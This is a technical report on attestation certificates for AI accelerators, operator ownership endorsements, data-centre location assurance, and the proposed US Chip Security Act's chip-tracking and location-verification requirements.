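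Tenant certificates could help detect a swapped accelerator. A company that had certified all eight accelerators at the start of its lease could challenge them again a month later, and a replacement for A3 would have no certificate from that company. But the device has memory for only one tenant certificate at a time, as Fabrizio Damato of AMD noted in a proposed addition to the draft, *Expanding "Issuing and provisioning an identity certificate" in Device Identity Provisioning Specification* (2025). Damato wrote that higher-level software would have to coordinate several tenants on one device.

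Owner certificates can also make it harder for a chip's maker to track it, which appeals to operators but could make a registry less effective. OpenPRoT is an open firmware project for the security chip that oversees a server's other components. Its guide *Attestation* lists "privacy from manufacturer tracking" among the benefits of an owner's identity. A maker that never sees its own certificate in use has less opportunity to learn where the chip went. If export-control officials relied on the maker for that information, widespread use of owner certificates could leave them knowing less than before.

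### What an ordinary certificate request leaves out

To issue a certificate for A3, the operator needs one of A3's public keys. The usual way to get it is a certificate signing request (CSR). If P is the public key and p is the matching private key, the request is

CSR = (P, details, Sign(p, (P, details))).

The signature proves that the sender holds p. It does not prove that p is inside A3.

An intruder who controls the server's management controller, which carries messages between the operator and A3, can intercept the operator's request for a CSR. The intruder's software then creates its own key pair and returns a valid CSR with A3's name in it. If the operator signs it, the intruder can pass off software on any computer as A3. The draft's contributors say that SPDM 1.3's standard command for requesting a CSR from a device has this weakness.

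Their remedy is to put the CSR in an envelope that the device signs with a key the operator can already check. The operator sends a fresh nonce n. A3 returns the envelope E and its signature:

E = (CSR, list of inputs to the key, n), s = Sign(A3's runtime key, E).

The runtime key's certificates lead back to the maker's root. The intruder can still create a key pair, but cannot produce s without A3's runtime key. The operator can use the list of inputs to confirm that it is certifying the LDevID rather than a key that will change with the next firmware update.

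Some devices cannot use the LDevID to sign a request. For these, the contributors allow a CSR with zeroes in place of its own signature. The request then contains no direct proof that the device holds the private key, so the operator has to rely on the envelope, and therefore on firmware that the maker's certificate covers.

The problem also arises outside chips. The internet standards draft *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) adds attestation evidence to ordinary certificate requests so that a certificate authority can check, for example, whether a key is inside a hardware security module.

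### Enrolling accelerator A3

CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* sets out the procedure for Caliptra. By default, slot 0 holds the maker's certificate chain and nobody can change it. Slot 1 is unused, slot 2 is for the owner and slot 3 is for the tenant.

The operator first has to establish itself as A3's owner through a separate SPDM authorisation standard, with a command called TAKE_OWNERSHIP. Enrolment then proceeds as follows:

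1. **Vendor attestation.** The operator challenges A3 through slot 0 and checks the chain up to the maker's root.
2. **Key discovery.** The operator asks about key pair 1, the LDevID. A3 reports that it has three key pairs available for enrolment, and that no slot yet holds a certificate for this one.
3. **Slot discovery.** The operator asks which slot belongs to which party, in case A3 differs from the default.
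4. **Request.** The operator sends a nonce and receives the CSR for the LDevID in a signed envelope.
5. **Issue.** The operator checks the envelope and signs a certificate for the LDevID with its own certificate authority.
6. **Installation.** The operator writes the new chain to slot 2. A3 accepts it only over a secure session, with proof that the operator has authority over the slot, or both.
7. **Confirmation.** The operator asks about key pair 1 again. A3 returns the value 4, which is 100 in binary. Counting from zero on the right, the 1 is in position 2, so slot 2 now holds a certificate for this key.
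8. **Use.** From then on, the operator can request attestations from slot 2 and check them against its own root.

CHIPS Alliance restricts step 6 because an attacker who could write freely to the slots could install a false certificate, delete a real one, or wear out the flash memory with repeated writes. Caliptra also limits how often anyone can perform these operations and keeps an audit log of them.

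Steps 2 and 4 need no such permission, so if the operator let an inspector reach A3 over its network, the inspector could request the LDevID without an owner's credential and sign a certificate for it. The inspector would not have to write the certificate to the chip, because the draft allows an issuer to deliver certificates to verifiers by other means.

### Matching the owner's certificate to the maker's

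After enrolment, A3 has two chains that meet at the same key:

| Slot | Chain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Maker's root, IDevID, LDevID, first firmware key, runtime key |
| 2 | Operator's root, LDevID, first firmware key, runtime key |

The operator installs only the upper part of its certificate chain. During discussion of *Device Identity Provisioning* (Damato, 2025), a longer proposal for the draft's missing parts, a reviewer pointed out that the device has to add its own firmware certificates to the end.

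A registry could use this overlap by challenging A3, requesting both certificate chains, checking each against its root, and comparing the public keys for the LDevID. If the keys match, the maker's certificate and the operator's certificate refer to the same chip. The registry could make this connection without access to the operator's private database, which it would need with Google's Titan or AWS's Nitro.

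Both chains move with A3, so the match does not show where A3 is. The operator's certificate shows only that the operator enrolled A3 at some point, and the operator may no longer have it.

Some chips will have no maker's certificate to match. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, slides by engineers at Google and Microsoft, describe three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who certifies the IDevID | What the owner starts with |
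|---|---|---|
| One company is both maker and owner | That company | A certified chip, or a request saved for later certification |
| A maker builds chips for one owner | The owner, when the chips arrive | A chip with a factory secret but no certified IDevID |
| A maker sells on the open market | The maker | A fully certified chip, ready for field entropy |

In the second arrangement, the maker collects the certificate requests at the factory and sends them securely to the owner, who relies on that delivery instead of a signature by the maker's authority. A custom accelerator built this way could have a good cryptographic identity signed only by the operator. Operators' own accelerators are the obvious candidates, but Trippel and colleagues name no products, so their slides don't show whether Google's TPUs or Microsoft's Maia chips follow this pattern.

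### If the maker's signing key leaks

An operator that certifies A3 still depends on the maker at enrolment. The draft acknowledges this and describes the trust as point-in-time, meaning that the operator has to believe the maker's certificate when it signs its own but not afterwards.

Suppose an attacker steals the accelerator maker's signing key on 1 June. The attacker can now write a convincing vendor certificate for a counterfeit accelerator, or for a piece of software that imitates one. The effect on the operator depends on when it enrolled each device:

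| Device | Check against the maker's root | Check against the operator's root |
|---|---|---|
| A3, enrolled in May | Passes, but so would a forgery | Passes, and the leak gives no reason to doubt it |
| Counterfeit that the operator never enrolled | Passes until the maker revokes the stolen authority | Fails |
| Counterfeit that the operator enrolled in July | Passes until the maker revokes the stolen authority | Passes until the operator revokes its own certificate |

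The July case is the dangerous one, because the operator has issued its own genuine certificate on the basis of a forged identity. Revoking the maker's certificate doesn't revoke the operator's. The operator has to find every device it enrolled after the theft, and companies may not learn the date of a theft until long afterwards, if at all. The operator would need a record of when it enrolled each device and which maker certificate it relied on, much like the mapping that OpenTitan expects an owner to keep.

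The draft permits other evidence of authenticity during enrolment, so an operator can reduce the risk by checking delivery records, for example. If the maker's invoice lists eight serial numbers but the operator finds nine devices, the operator should not accept the unlisted device because of a valid signature alone.

A registry should be careful about counting an owner certificate as independent evidence that a chip is genuine, because the operator usually had the same evidence as everyone else, the maker's signature. The certificate does add evidence about who enrolled the chip, and it records that the operator judged the chip genuine before any later leak.

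### Deactivation and revocation

A certificate can also stop working without anyone revoking it. The draft calls this deactivation, and it happens when one of the inputs to a key changes.

Suppose a tenant certifies A3's first firmware key while the chip runs firmware F1. If the operator then installs F2, A3 calculates a different key and can no longer sign with the old one, so the tenant's certificate stops working. If the operator reinstalls F1, A3 calculates the old key and the certificate works again.

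This is convenient if the operator had a good reason to go back to F1. But if F1 has a security flaw, an attacker who reinstalls it recovers an identity that the tenant thought was gone. A tenant that wants to withdraw the certificate permanently has to revoke it.

An LDevID certificate is more stable because firmware updates don't affect the LDevID key. Either the LDevID or the IDevID could therefore serve as the lasting hardware identity that a registry needs to record.

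### Resale

The maker's certificate in slot 0 stays with A3 when an operator sells it. What happens to the owner's certificate depends on the design.

According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the previous owner or the silicon creator must sign the transfer. The chip then generates a new random secret for the new owner, which changes the Owner Identity key. The chip cannot reproduce the old secret, so the previous owner's certificate cannot become usable again.

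A new owner can still have trouble checking where the chip came from. If a previous owner updated one of the early boot stages, the Creator Identity and its certificate may no longer be valid. OpenTitan acknowledges in a footnote that, without a federated registry, the buyer then has to trust whatever Creator Identity certificate the seller provides. A chip registry would have the same problem with second-hand chips, where a dishonest seller has the most to gain from a false history.

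CHIPS Alliance's procedure for Caliptra does not include a step for erasing the owner's certificate slot, slot 2, before a sale. The group considered writing the certificates in a secure place and then locking the device, but rejected this because owners need to be able to resell and reuse hardware. The slots therefore stay writable, and the authorisation standard determines who may write to them.

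In a separate Open Compute Project specification on device ownership transfer, Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA cover the keys that determine which firmware a device will run. They say that none of the owner's key material should remain on a retired device. They list two public keys to erase, one used to approve the owner's firmware and one used to lock it in place, but they do not list identity certificates.

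Erasing those two keys would not change the LDevID, which depends on the factory secret and the field entropy. If the operator sold A3 and forgot to clear slot 2, A3 could keep presenting a valid certificate under the old operator's root until that operator revoked it or the buyer replaced it. The buyer might not be able to change the LDevID. Trippel and colleagues note that nobody can erase a programmed fuse word, so new field entropy would require spare fuses.

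An old owner certificate is therefore poor evidence of who has the chip now. A registry would need the seller to report the sale and revoke the certificate, and the buyer to enrol the chip again.

For their design, Hillier and Zhang recommend that attestations include the device's ownership state and measurements of the owner's keys. If A3 reported a different owner key at the next inspection, the inspector would have reason to ask about a sale. The change would not prove a sale, because owners also replace their keys for ordinary reasons, and in one of the design's modes the device loses the owner's key whenever it loses power.

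The same design still lets the maker remove a lost owner's keys during repairs and return the device to its default state, unless the maker offers an option to disable this and the owner has used it. The first person to claim an unowned device needs no permission from the maker, so taking ownership in this technical sense does not prove a lawful purchase. Hillier and Zhang accept the risk that a thief might claim a device first in return for a simpler process, and rely on attestation and recovery to limit the damage.

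### An unfinished specification

In January 2026 the Open Compute Project's draft still had gaps in the parts that different companies would need to implement in the same way:

| Part of the draft | State in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed envelope for a certificate request | Defined in detail |
| Discovering which keys a device has | Blank |
| Installing a certificate | Names the SPDM command, details missing |
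| Choosing a certificate during attestation | Refers to the slot number, details missing |
| Confidential computing | Blank |
| Certificate revocation | Out of scope |

Damato had proposed text for several of these parts in October 2025, and the proposal was still open in March 2026. It lets an operator address a certificate to the "owner" or "tenant" instead of a numbered slot, so that the device can manage its own storage. CHIPS Alliance's procedure for Caliptra already uses a command from the proposal to find out who each slot belongs to. The January draft did not contain that command, so a device built to that draft alone might not respond to it.

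In May 2026, *device-identity-provisioning* (Damato, 2026) proposed a way to discover a device's keys. A request for key pair 0, a number that SPDM does not assign to any real key, would return a signed list of the device's key pairs and the inputs to each. Reviewers found that the example wrongly listed the first firmware as an input to the IDevID. An operator chooses a key by its inputs, so such an error could leave it with a certificate that stops working at the next update.

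The May proposal also makes the envelope's signature compulsory. The January draft let a requester ask for an unsigned envelope, which would bring back the weakness of an ordinary CSR, and Damato changed this after reviewers objected. They also pointed out that the formal definition still marked the nonce as optional, while the accompanying text required it. The May proposal, which was open in June 2026, also renames the main request, so any existing software would have to change.

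The draft leaves revocation out of scope, which is a more lasting problem than the blank parts. It explains how an owner gets a certificate from the maker's evidence, but it gives the maker no standard way to tell the owner that the evidence can no longer be trusted. Two operators could both follow the specification, and one might stop accepting a revoked accelerator within an hour while the other accepted it for years.

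It is also unclear which certificate a cloud customer would see. A reviewer of the September 2025 proposal suggested that attestation reports for confidential virtual machines use the maker's certificate chain by default, with a separate command to switch to the operator's. Damato closed that proposal in favour of the October one, and the confidential-computing part was still blank in January 2026. The reviewer's default would be better for an outsider because the maker's signature does not depend on the operator.

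The firmware for this is also at an early stage. CHIPS Alliance's procedure runs on Caliptra's companion controller, and in June 2026 its *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* was still at revision 0.9. OpenPRoT reports that its firmware implements the Open Compute Project specification, but several parts of its guide, including the one on SPDM, were still unwritten.

### What NVIDIA allows

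An owner can install a certificate only if the maker has built in a way to do it. NVIDIA's rules differ even among its networking products.

NVIDIA's strictest rule applies to its external roots of trust, separate security chips like those in the GB200 NVL switch tray. In March 2026, NVIDIA wrote that it does not support attestation certificates from any issuer but itself on these chips. Consistent with this, the eight SPDM 1.1 commands it listed in December 2025 for collecting measurements from these systems include none that requests a CSR or installs a certificate. Caliptra's enrolment procedure needs SPDM 1.3 or later.

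NVIDIA lets customers install their own certificate chains on some of its other devices. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the ConnectX-9 network adapter, which keeps NVIDIA's chain in slot 0 and accepts customers' chains in other slots. Customers can also install their own chains on the older ConnectX-8 and, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, on the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors.

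An operator with both kinds of device could enrol the network cards under its own root but would have to keep NVIDIA's root for the switch trays. So the single root that the Open Compute Project's contributors offer as a convenience would not cover the whole fleet. Google's method of listing the right root for each device in a signed policy handles a mixed fleet more easily.

NVIDIA's position on GPUs is much less clear. The rule against other issuers' certificates covers the external roots of trust, and the permission to install them covers particular network devices, so neither establishes which certificates a GPU accepts. NVIDIA's part in writing the Open Compute Project draft suggests some interest in owner certificates but does not commit the company to supporting them in any GPU.

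NVIDIA's GPU documentation centres on its own signatures. *GPU Claims* lists the results that NVIDIA's checking service reports, including the expiry date, current status and any revocation reason for the certificates behind the GPU firmware's reference values. Intel lets customers check GPU evidence locally, without sending it to NVIDIA each time, but the local check still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

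If A3 were an NVIDIA GPU that accepted an owner certificate, the operator could use its own root to confirm that the answer came from A3, but it would still need NVIDIA's reference values to judge the firmware. Until NVIDIA documents an owner slot for its GPUs, a registry should assume NVIDIA's certificate is the only one inside them, and get the operator's statement about who holds the chip from a source outside the GPU.

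## 2025 to 2026: Operators vouching for where a chipmaker's device is held

Suppose a company that rents out AI computing tells a customer that its servers are in a large operator's data centre. The customer sends a challenge to accelerator A3 and checks the answer against the chipmaker's root. A correct answer shows that a fresh challenge was answered with a genuine key, but the company could return the same answer if it kept A3 elsewhere, or if it had sold the chip and was relaying the challenge to the buyer. The certificates don't show who holds A3 now either, because the maker signed its certificate before shipping the chip and an owner certificate can stay on a chip after a sale.

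Custody also affects how far the signature can be trusted. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are designed to protect confidential virtual machines from hostile host software. But as *Proof of Cloud* points out, their threat models exclude attackers who actively tamper with the hardware. They assume the machine is in a data centre that keeps such attackers out, but their attestations contain no evidence of this. Research in 2025 showed that physical access to a machine can undermine its vendor attestation keys.

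Several groups have since proposed adding a statement about custody to the chipmaker's signature. The statement would come from either the operator or people who have inspected the machines.

### Intel's ownership endorsements

A Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) set out the format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft for the internet standards body. The machine's owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager, signs the endorsement. Intel does not sign it, although all three authors work there.

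An endorsement refers to a machine by its Platform Instance Identity (PIID), a 16- or 32-byte number that appears in SGX and TDX attestations. According to *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), the machine generates this number when it is installed, and the provider then certifies that the number belongs to its inventory.

Suppose the example server's host processor is an Intel chip and its PIID is p. With the owner name and dates from the draft's own example, the endorsement E and its signature s would be

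E = (p, "csp.example", 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031), s = Sign(operator's key, E).

A customer's software would check it as follows:

1. It verifies the processor's attestation up to Intel's root and reads the PIID.
2. It verifies s up to the operator's root, which the customer must have obtained separately.
3. It confirms that the date falls within both the endorsement's validity period and that of the operator's certificates.
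4. It compares the PIID in the attestation with p over the full length.

If everything matches, the software reports the owner's name, and the customer decides whether that owner is acceptable. Bronk and colleagues recommend reporting the signer's name too, because one company may sign on behalf of another.

The endorsement names an owner but gives no address, so the machine could be in any of csp.example's buildings. It also doesn't cover accelerators, so if a technician removed A3, the host processor would keep its PIID and the check would still pass.

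Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements. The creation tool makes them valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends a short period. Expiry matters because the format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. An operator can work around this by signing the endorsements for each batch of servers under a separate intermediate certificate, but revoking that certificate cancels every endorsement in the batch.

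The PIID would make a poor registry entry because a factory reset replaces it. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset when a machine changes hands, so that the old owner's endorsement no longer matches. This protects the buyer, but in a registry that relied on PIIDs, one machine would seem to disappear and a new one to appear. *Proof of Cloud* mentions another Intel number, the Processor Registration ID, that never changes, but the endorsement does not use it.

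As a shared format, POE could still let customers check evidence from different operators with the same software. Azure and Google Cloud already give customers partial evidence that a machine belongs to the operator, but Flashbots, a blockchain research company, objects that they use proprietary formats under separate certificate authorities. Customers using POE would still need a root certificate from each operator, because the draft leaves each verifier to decide which signers to trust.

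### Data Center Execution Assurance

*Proof of Cloud*, by researchers at Flashbots, the Technical University of Munich and Imperial College London, proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a design that covers the software beneath a virtual machine, which POE does not cover. In DCEA, Intel's certificates cover the processor's attestation, and the operator signs a certificate for the endorsement key, a key pair unique to the server's TPM.

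The design is meant to defeat what the researchers call a mix-and-match attack. An attacker runs a virtual machine on a server at home and forwards any request meant for the TPM to an uncompromised server in a data centre. The customer receives two genuine signatures, but they come from different machines.

In the more demanding version, the customer's virtual machine runs on a rented physical server whose host software nobody trusts. The check then works like this:

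1. At start-up, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM software. It records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half, K.
3. The virtual machine puts H(K) in its own attestation, which chains to Intel's root.
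4. The customer checks both certificate chains, the nonce and H(K). The customer also checks that the processor and the virtual TPM recorded the same start-up measurements.

The TPM's certificate identifies a single machine, which matching measurements do not. The design also seems to need the approved host software to answer only virtual machines on its own server. Otherwise a virtual machine elsewhere could obtain K from it, and every value would match. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also mention a time limit on answers, which would expose any relayed over a long distance.

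*Proof of Cloud* includes a formal proof that an attacker who controls the host software cannot pass off a machine elsewhere as one in the data centre. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, that nobody tampers with machines in the operator's building, and that the operator certifies only TPMs that belong there. The customer therefore has to trust the operator about the location.

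The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with TDX and ran each operation 500 times. A virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to answer, the processor's attestation took 0.05 seconds and the comparison took 0.2 seconds, for a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. A physical TPM took 0.55 seconds, and attestation on the researchers' own server took 1.1 seconds, so a check on a rented physical server might take closer to two seconds. Either check would be fast enough to run at the start of a session.

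Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud providers compared, only Google offered everything needed for both versions of the design. The researchers left out AWS's Nitro attestation because no other provider offers it.

None of DCEA's steps challenges an accelerator, so all eight accelerators could be removed from the example server without changing the result. Its evidence can still give some idea of location, because a virtual TPM's certificates often include the cloud region and zone. The researchers treat this as a privacy problem. They suggest doing the comparison inside the virtual machine and releasing only a yes or no, or using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the certificate came from an approved provider without revealing which one. Both methods would hide details that would be useful in a registry.

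### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

Outsiders can also vouch for a machine after inspecting it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database for checking that confidential workloads run on legitimate cloud hardware. According to *Proof of Cloud*, a page by alliance member iExec, each entry links a hardware ID to one physical machine in a specific location, and several members must approve it.

zkVerify (2025), another member, reported in December 2025 that the first inspection had covered five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb, with a sixth to follow. The participants used prepared scripts, sent random challenges, verified TDX attestations on the spot and compared hashes of their results. The registry is append-only, meaning that members can add entries but cannot alter old ones.

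The best available description of the later checks is *trust server*, an unofficial copy of the alliance's software documentation that may be out of date. The software reads a hardware ID from an Intel or AMD processor's attestation and looks it up in lists of approved and blocked machines. If the machine passes, the software returns a signed token. The documentation does not list accelerators among the supported hardware.

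This is the only one of the three schemes in which people other than the operator sign the statement about location. It is tiny compared with a large cloud, and iExec's member list does not include Google, Microsoft or AWS.

### When two signers are better than one

The case for a second signature is that an attacker would have to defeat both signers. Let a be the chance that the maker's statement about a device is false, b the chance that the operator's is false, and c the chance of a shared event that falsifies both. If the failures are otherwise unrelated,

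P(both false) = c + (1 − c)ab.

To illustrate with invented values, if a and b were both 0.01 and there were no shared cause, both statements would be false in 1 of 10,000 cases. If c were 0.005, that would rise to about 51 in 10,000, and making either signer more careful on its own would hardly reduce it.

The formula also assumes that the statements are about the same device. In a mix-and-match attack, both statements are true and both keys are safe, but the statements describe different machines.

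POE protects well against the theft of one machine's vendor key. Intel's certificate for that machine contains its PIID, so a thief who took the key from a server in a garage could forge attestations only for that machine's PIID, which no operator had endorsed. The theft of Intel's certificate-signing key would be much worse, because the thief could sign a certificate containing an endorsed PIID, and the operator's genuine endorsement would match it.

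DCEA is less clearly protected, because its proof assumes that processor signatures cannot be forged. Someone with a leaked processor key might be able to write a false attestation that names the TPM key of a real cloud server. To catch this, the customer would need to know which processor belongs with which TPM. *Proof of Cloud* suggests using POE and DCEA together, which would help here because the operator would not have endorsed the processor in the false attestation.

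A dishonest operator is the hardest case. It controls its own signing key and has physical access to every vendor key in its building, so it could cause both failures. Two signatures may give nearly independent protection against an outside thief but no more protection than one against the operator. AWS is both vendor and operator for its Trainium chips, so both signatures would come from the same company.

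For A3, the second signature would have to refer to A3's own key or serial number, not to the host processor. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think other manufacturers could in theory adopt POE's design. An accelerator maker would have to include a suitable identifier in its attestations, and operators would have to sign an endorsement for each chip. Google already signs similar statements in its attestation policies, but only for its own use.

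### An operator reporting on itself

Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations*, a set of research notes from June 2025, raises the objection that customers must trust providers to supply a correct list of their machines. An operator that hid or moved accelerators could just as easily sign a false list.

*Proof of Cloud* replies that an operator caught attacking its own machines would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is plausible when a bank or hospital is deciding whether to trust a large cloud company with its data. It is weaker for export control, where the operator's customer may want the chips moved and so would not complain.

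The reply also doesn't cover mistakes or a few corrupt employees. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who both worked on DCEA, concede that DCEA and POE depend on the provider's inventory records. An endorsed machine would continue to pass if someone removed it from its building. In the draft's example, a server removed on 1 July 2026 could present a valid endorsement for almost five more years unless the operator acted.

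As a remedy, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), an earlier paper by Rezabek and colleagues, suggests having an outside party certify the physical location, combined with intrusion detection. *Proof of Cloud* suggests tamper-evident enclosures for hardware outside the cloud and compares them to Apple's hardware-integrity programme. Apple's programme does not allow independent verification, so copying it would not solve the self-reporting problem.

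*Proof of Cloud* proposes a cheaper option, a public log that records every attestation key with its issuer and the date. An operator could not then show one list to customers and another to an inspector, and anyone could spot two virtual machines using the same key. But the log would not verify that its entries are true. The researchers also expect it to be hard to persuade cloud providers to publish the identifiers needed for the paper's privacy-preserving checks.

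One can also estimate a machine's location without asking the operator, by timing the machine's responses or using GPS. But according to *Proof of Cloud*, network noise makes timing inaccurate and GPS needs extra hardware. A rough estimate could still show that a machine is on the wrong continent, which may be enough for the location checks some lawmakers want.

Site inspection tests the operator's claim most directly. An inspector at the example server could read A3's serial number, send A3 a nonce over a local connection and compare the reply with the operator's list. The result would be reliable for that day if the inspector confirmed that the reply came from the chip in the slot. An operator that knew the date in advance could borrow accelerators to fill empty slots. Inspectors would therefore need to choose servers at short notice and check whether the same serial numbers appeared at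 another site.

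## 2025 to 2026: Chip-tracking law and what a shared registry would need

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of advanced AI chips to countries such as China, was close to becoming law by early December 2026. It would accept on-site inspection as one of several checks. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, which would amount to a chip registry.

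### What the act would require

The bill, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, originally gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered a longer and more flexible version, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The final text may differ from his.

Huizenga's version covers AI data-centre chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, so the record could omit chips in American operators' domestic data centres and chips bought in the US and then smuggled out.

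Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it. The options include:

| Mechanism | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | An inspector or auditor |
| Periodic statements that all chips are accounted for | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable |
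| Location checks by timing a chip's reply | The chip and a trusted server at a known place |

The draft calls the company's statement an attestation, but it concerns the company's stock and involves no signature from a device. Microsoft, for example, could comply by certifying verifiably that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of its chips, without challenging any accelerator. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) already contained this option, but covered only control and operation. Huizenga's version adds repair and disposal, which matters because a dishonest employee could use repairs to disguise a theft.

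It is less clear who would have to provide the mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the version a House committee approved in March, says the duty would fall on exporters. Huizenga's draft instead tells Commerce to seek public comment on which categories of people the requirement covers. The cost estimate also says that companies that produce, sell or transfer the chips without needing a licence would have to give Commerce information on request.

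The bill's reporting duty has weakened. In March, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, said it would direct Commerce to make companies report credible information about diversion. Under the June draft, the final rule "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

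The registry is also optional. Commerce may record each covered chip's location and current end-user, and may demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting it. The provision does not specify which number or key identifies an entry, or whether the end-user of a cloud accelerator is the operator that holds it or the tenant that runs software on it. The distinction matters because an accelerator could be in its approved location but have an unapproved user. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

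If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms by 29 July 2027, propose rules by 27 September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they put an undue burden on US competitiveness.

The bill would reach a vote as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. A July news item, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), reported that Senate leaders planned to include it. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version included it by November, while Kasanmascheff reports that the House had passed its version without comparable chip provisions. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs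 on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval the measure needed to enter the final package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

### Arguments over the bill

Supporters first point to weak enforcement. Smuggling routes cross many companies and countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, has very few people to trace them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argues that the US should export advanced chips only if it can be confident that they will not reach the Chinese military. According to FDD Action, Chinese technology founders say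 their main constraint is computing power, not money or engineers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA did not respond to the report. Its own tracking service, which it made compulsory for some customers at the end of November, is firmer evidence that some form of tracking works, although a service that works with cooperative customers could still fail against a determined smuggler.

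The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that location features could make the chips and the systems that depend on them easier to attack. The risk depends on the mechanism, because a location check adds software that has to answer outside messages, while an auditor with a list adds no code to a chip. Huizenga's draft does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area.

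Foreign customers may distrust a tracked chip even if it is secure. Transformer reports the argument that tracking could push them towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose products remain well behind. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned NVIDIA over its verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Better engineering will not fully remove this distrust, which depends on whom customers believe.

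Some critics want a stricter law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) disclaims legal expertise but makes the sound objection that the word "periodic" would allow audits on predictable dates instead of surprise visits. Rehman also notes that inspections are only one option, so Commerce could choose a mechanism without them.

### The identity behind a location check

The best-known location check measures the time a chip takes to answer. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends a nonce to the accelerator. The accelerator signs it, and the server records the round-trip time t. No signal travels faster than light, so the accelerator's distance d from the server must satisfy

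d ≤ ct/2,

where c is about 300 km per millisecond.

Suppose a company declares that accelerator A3 is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets a valid reply from it in 4 milliseconds. A3 must be within 600 km of the server. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, the reply would have taken at least 17 milliseconds. Network and software delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so they can cause a chip at its declared location to fail the test, but they can't help a distant chip pass.

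The result depends on which key signs the reply. If the check relied on the server's board identity, a smuggler could leave the motherboard in Kuala Lumpur and ship all eight accelerators to Shenzhen, and the board would still reply within 4 milliseconds. If the reply needs A3's own key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur has to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The method therefore normally uses the accelerator's internal key, which the chipmaker certifies. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that modern GPUs can already attest to their identity this way, and the method has worked in a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100.

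Under Huizenga's draft, too, early location checks would probably have to use keys that chips already contain, because the draft does not direct Commerce to require checks that need physical changes to hardware.

Operators could still take part by hosting the landmark servers. Grunewald's institute estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The H100 demonstration used Google Cloud servers instead. Using cloud servers would save money, but Google should not run the only landmark that checks chips in its own buildings, because it would control the landmark's clock and could report a shorter time than the one measured.

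NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence also relies on the chipmaker's identity for each GPU. Customers install software on their servers that sends information about their GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud service. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA confirms authenticity through its Remote Attestation Service, which needs no certificate from the operator. Fleet Intelligence can also list older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but doesn't offer attestation for them, so an inventory of H100s depends more heavily on what the customer's software reports.

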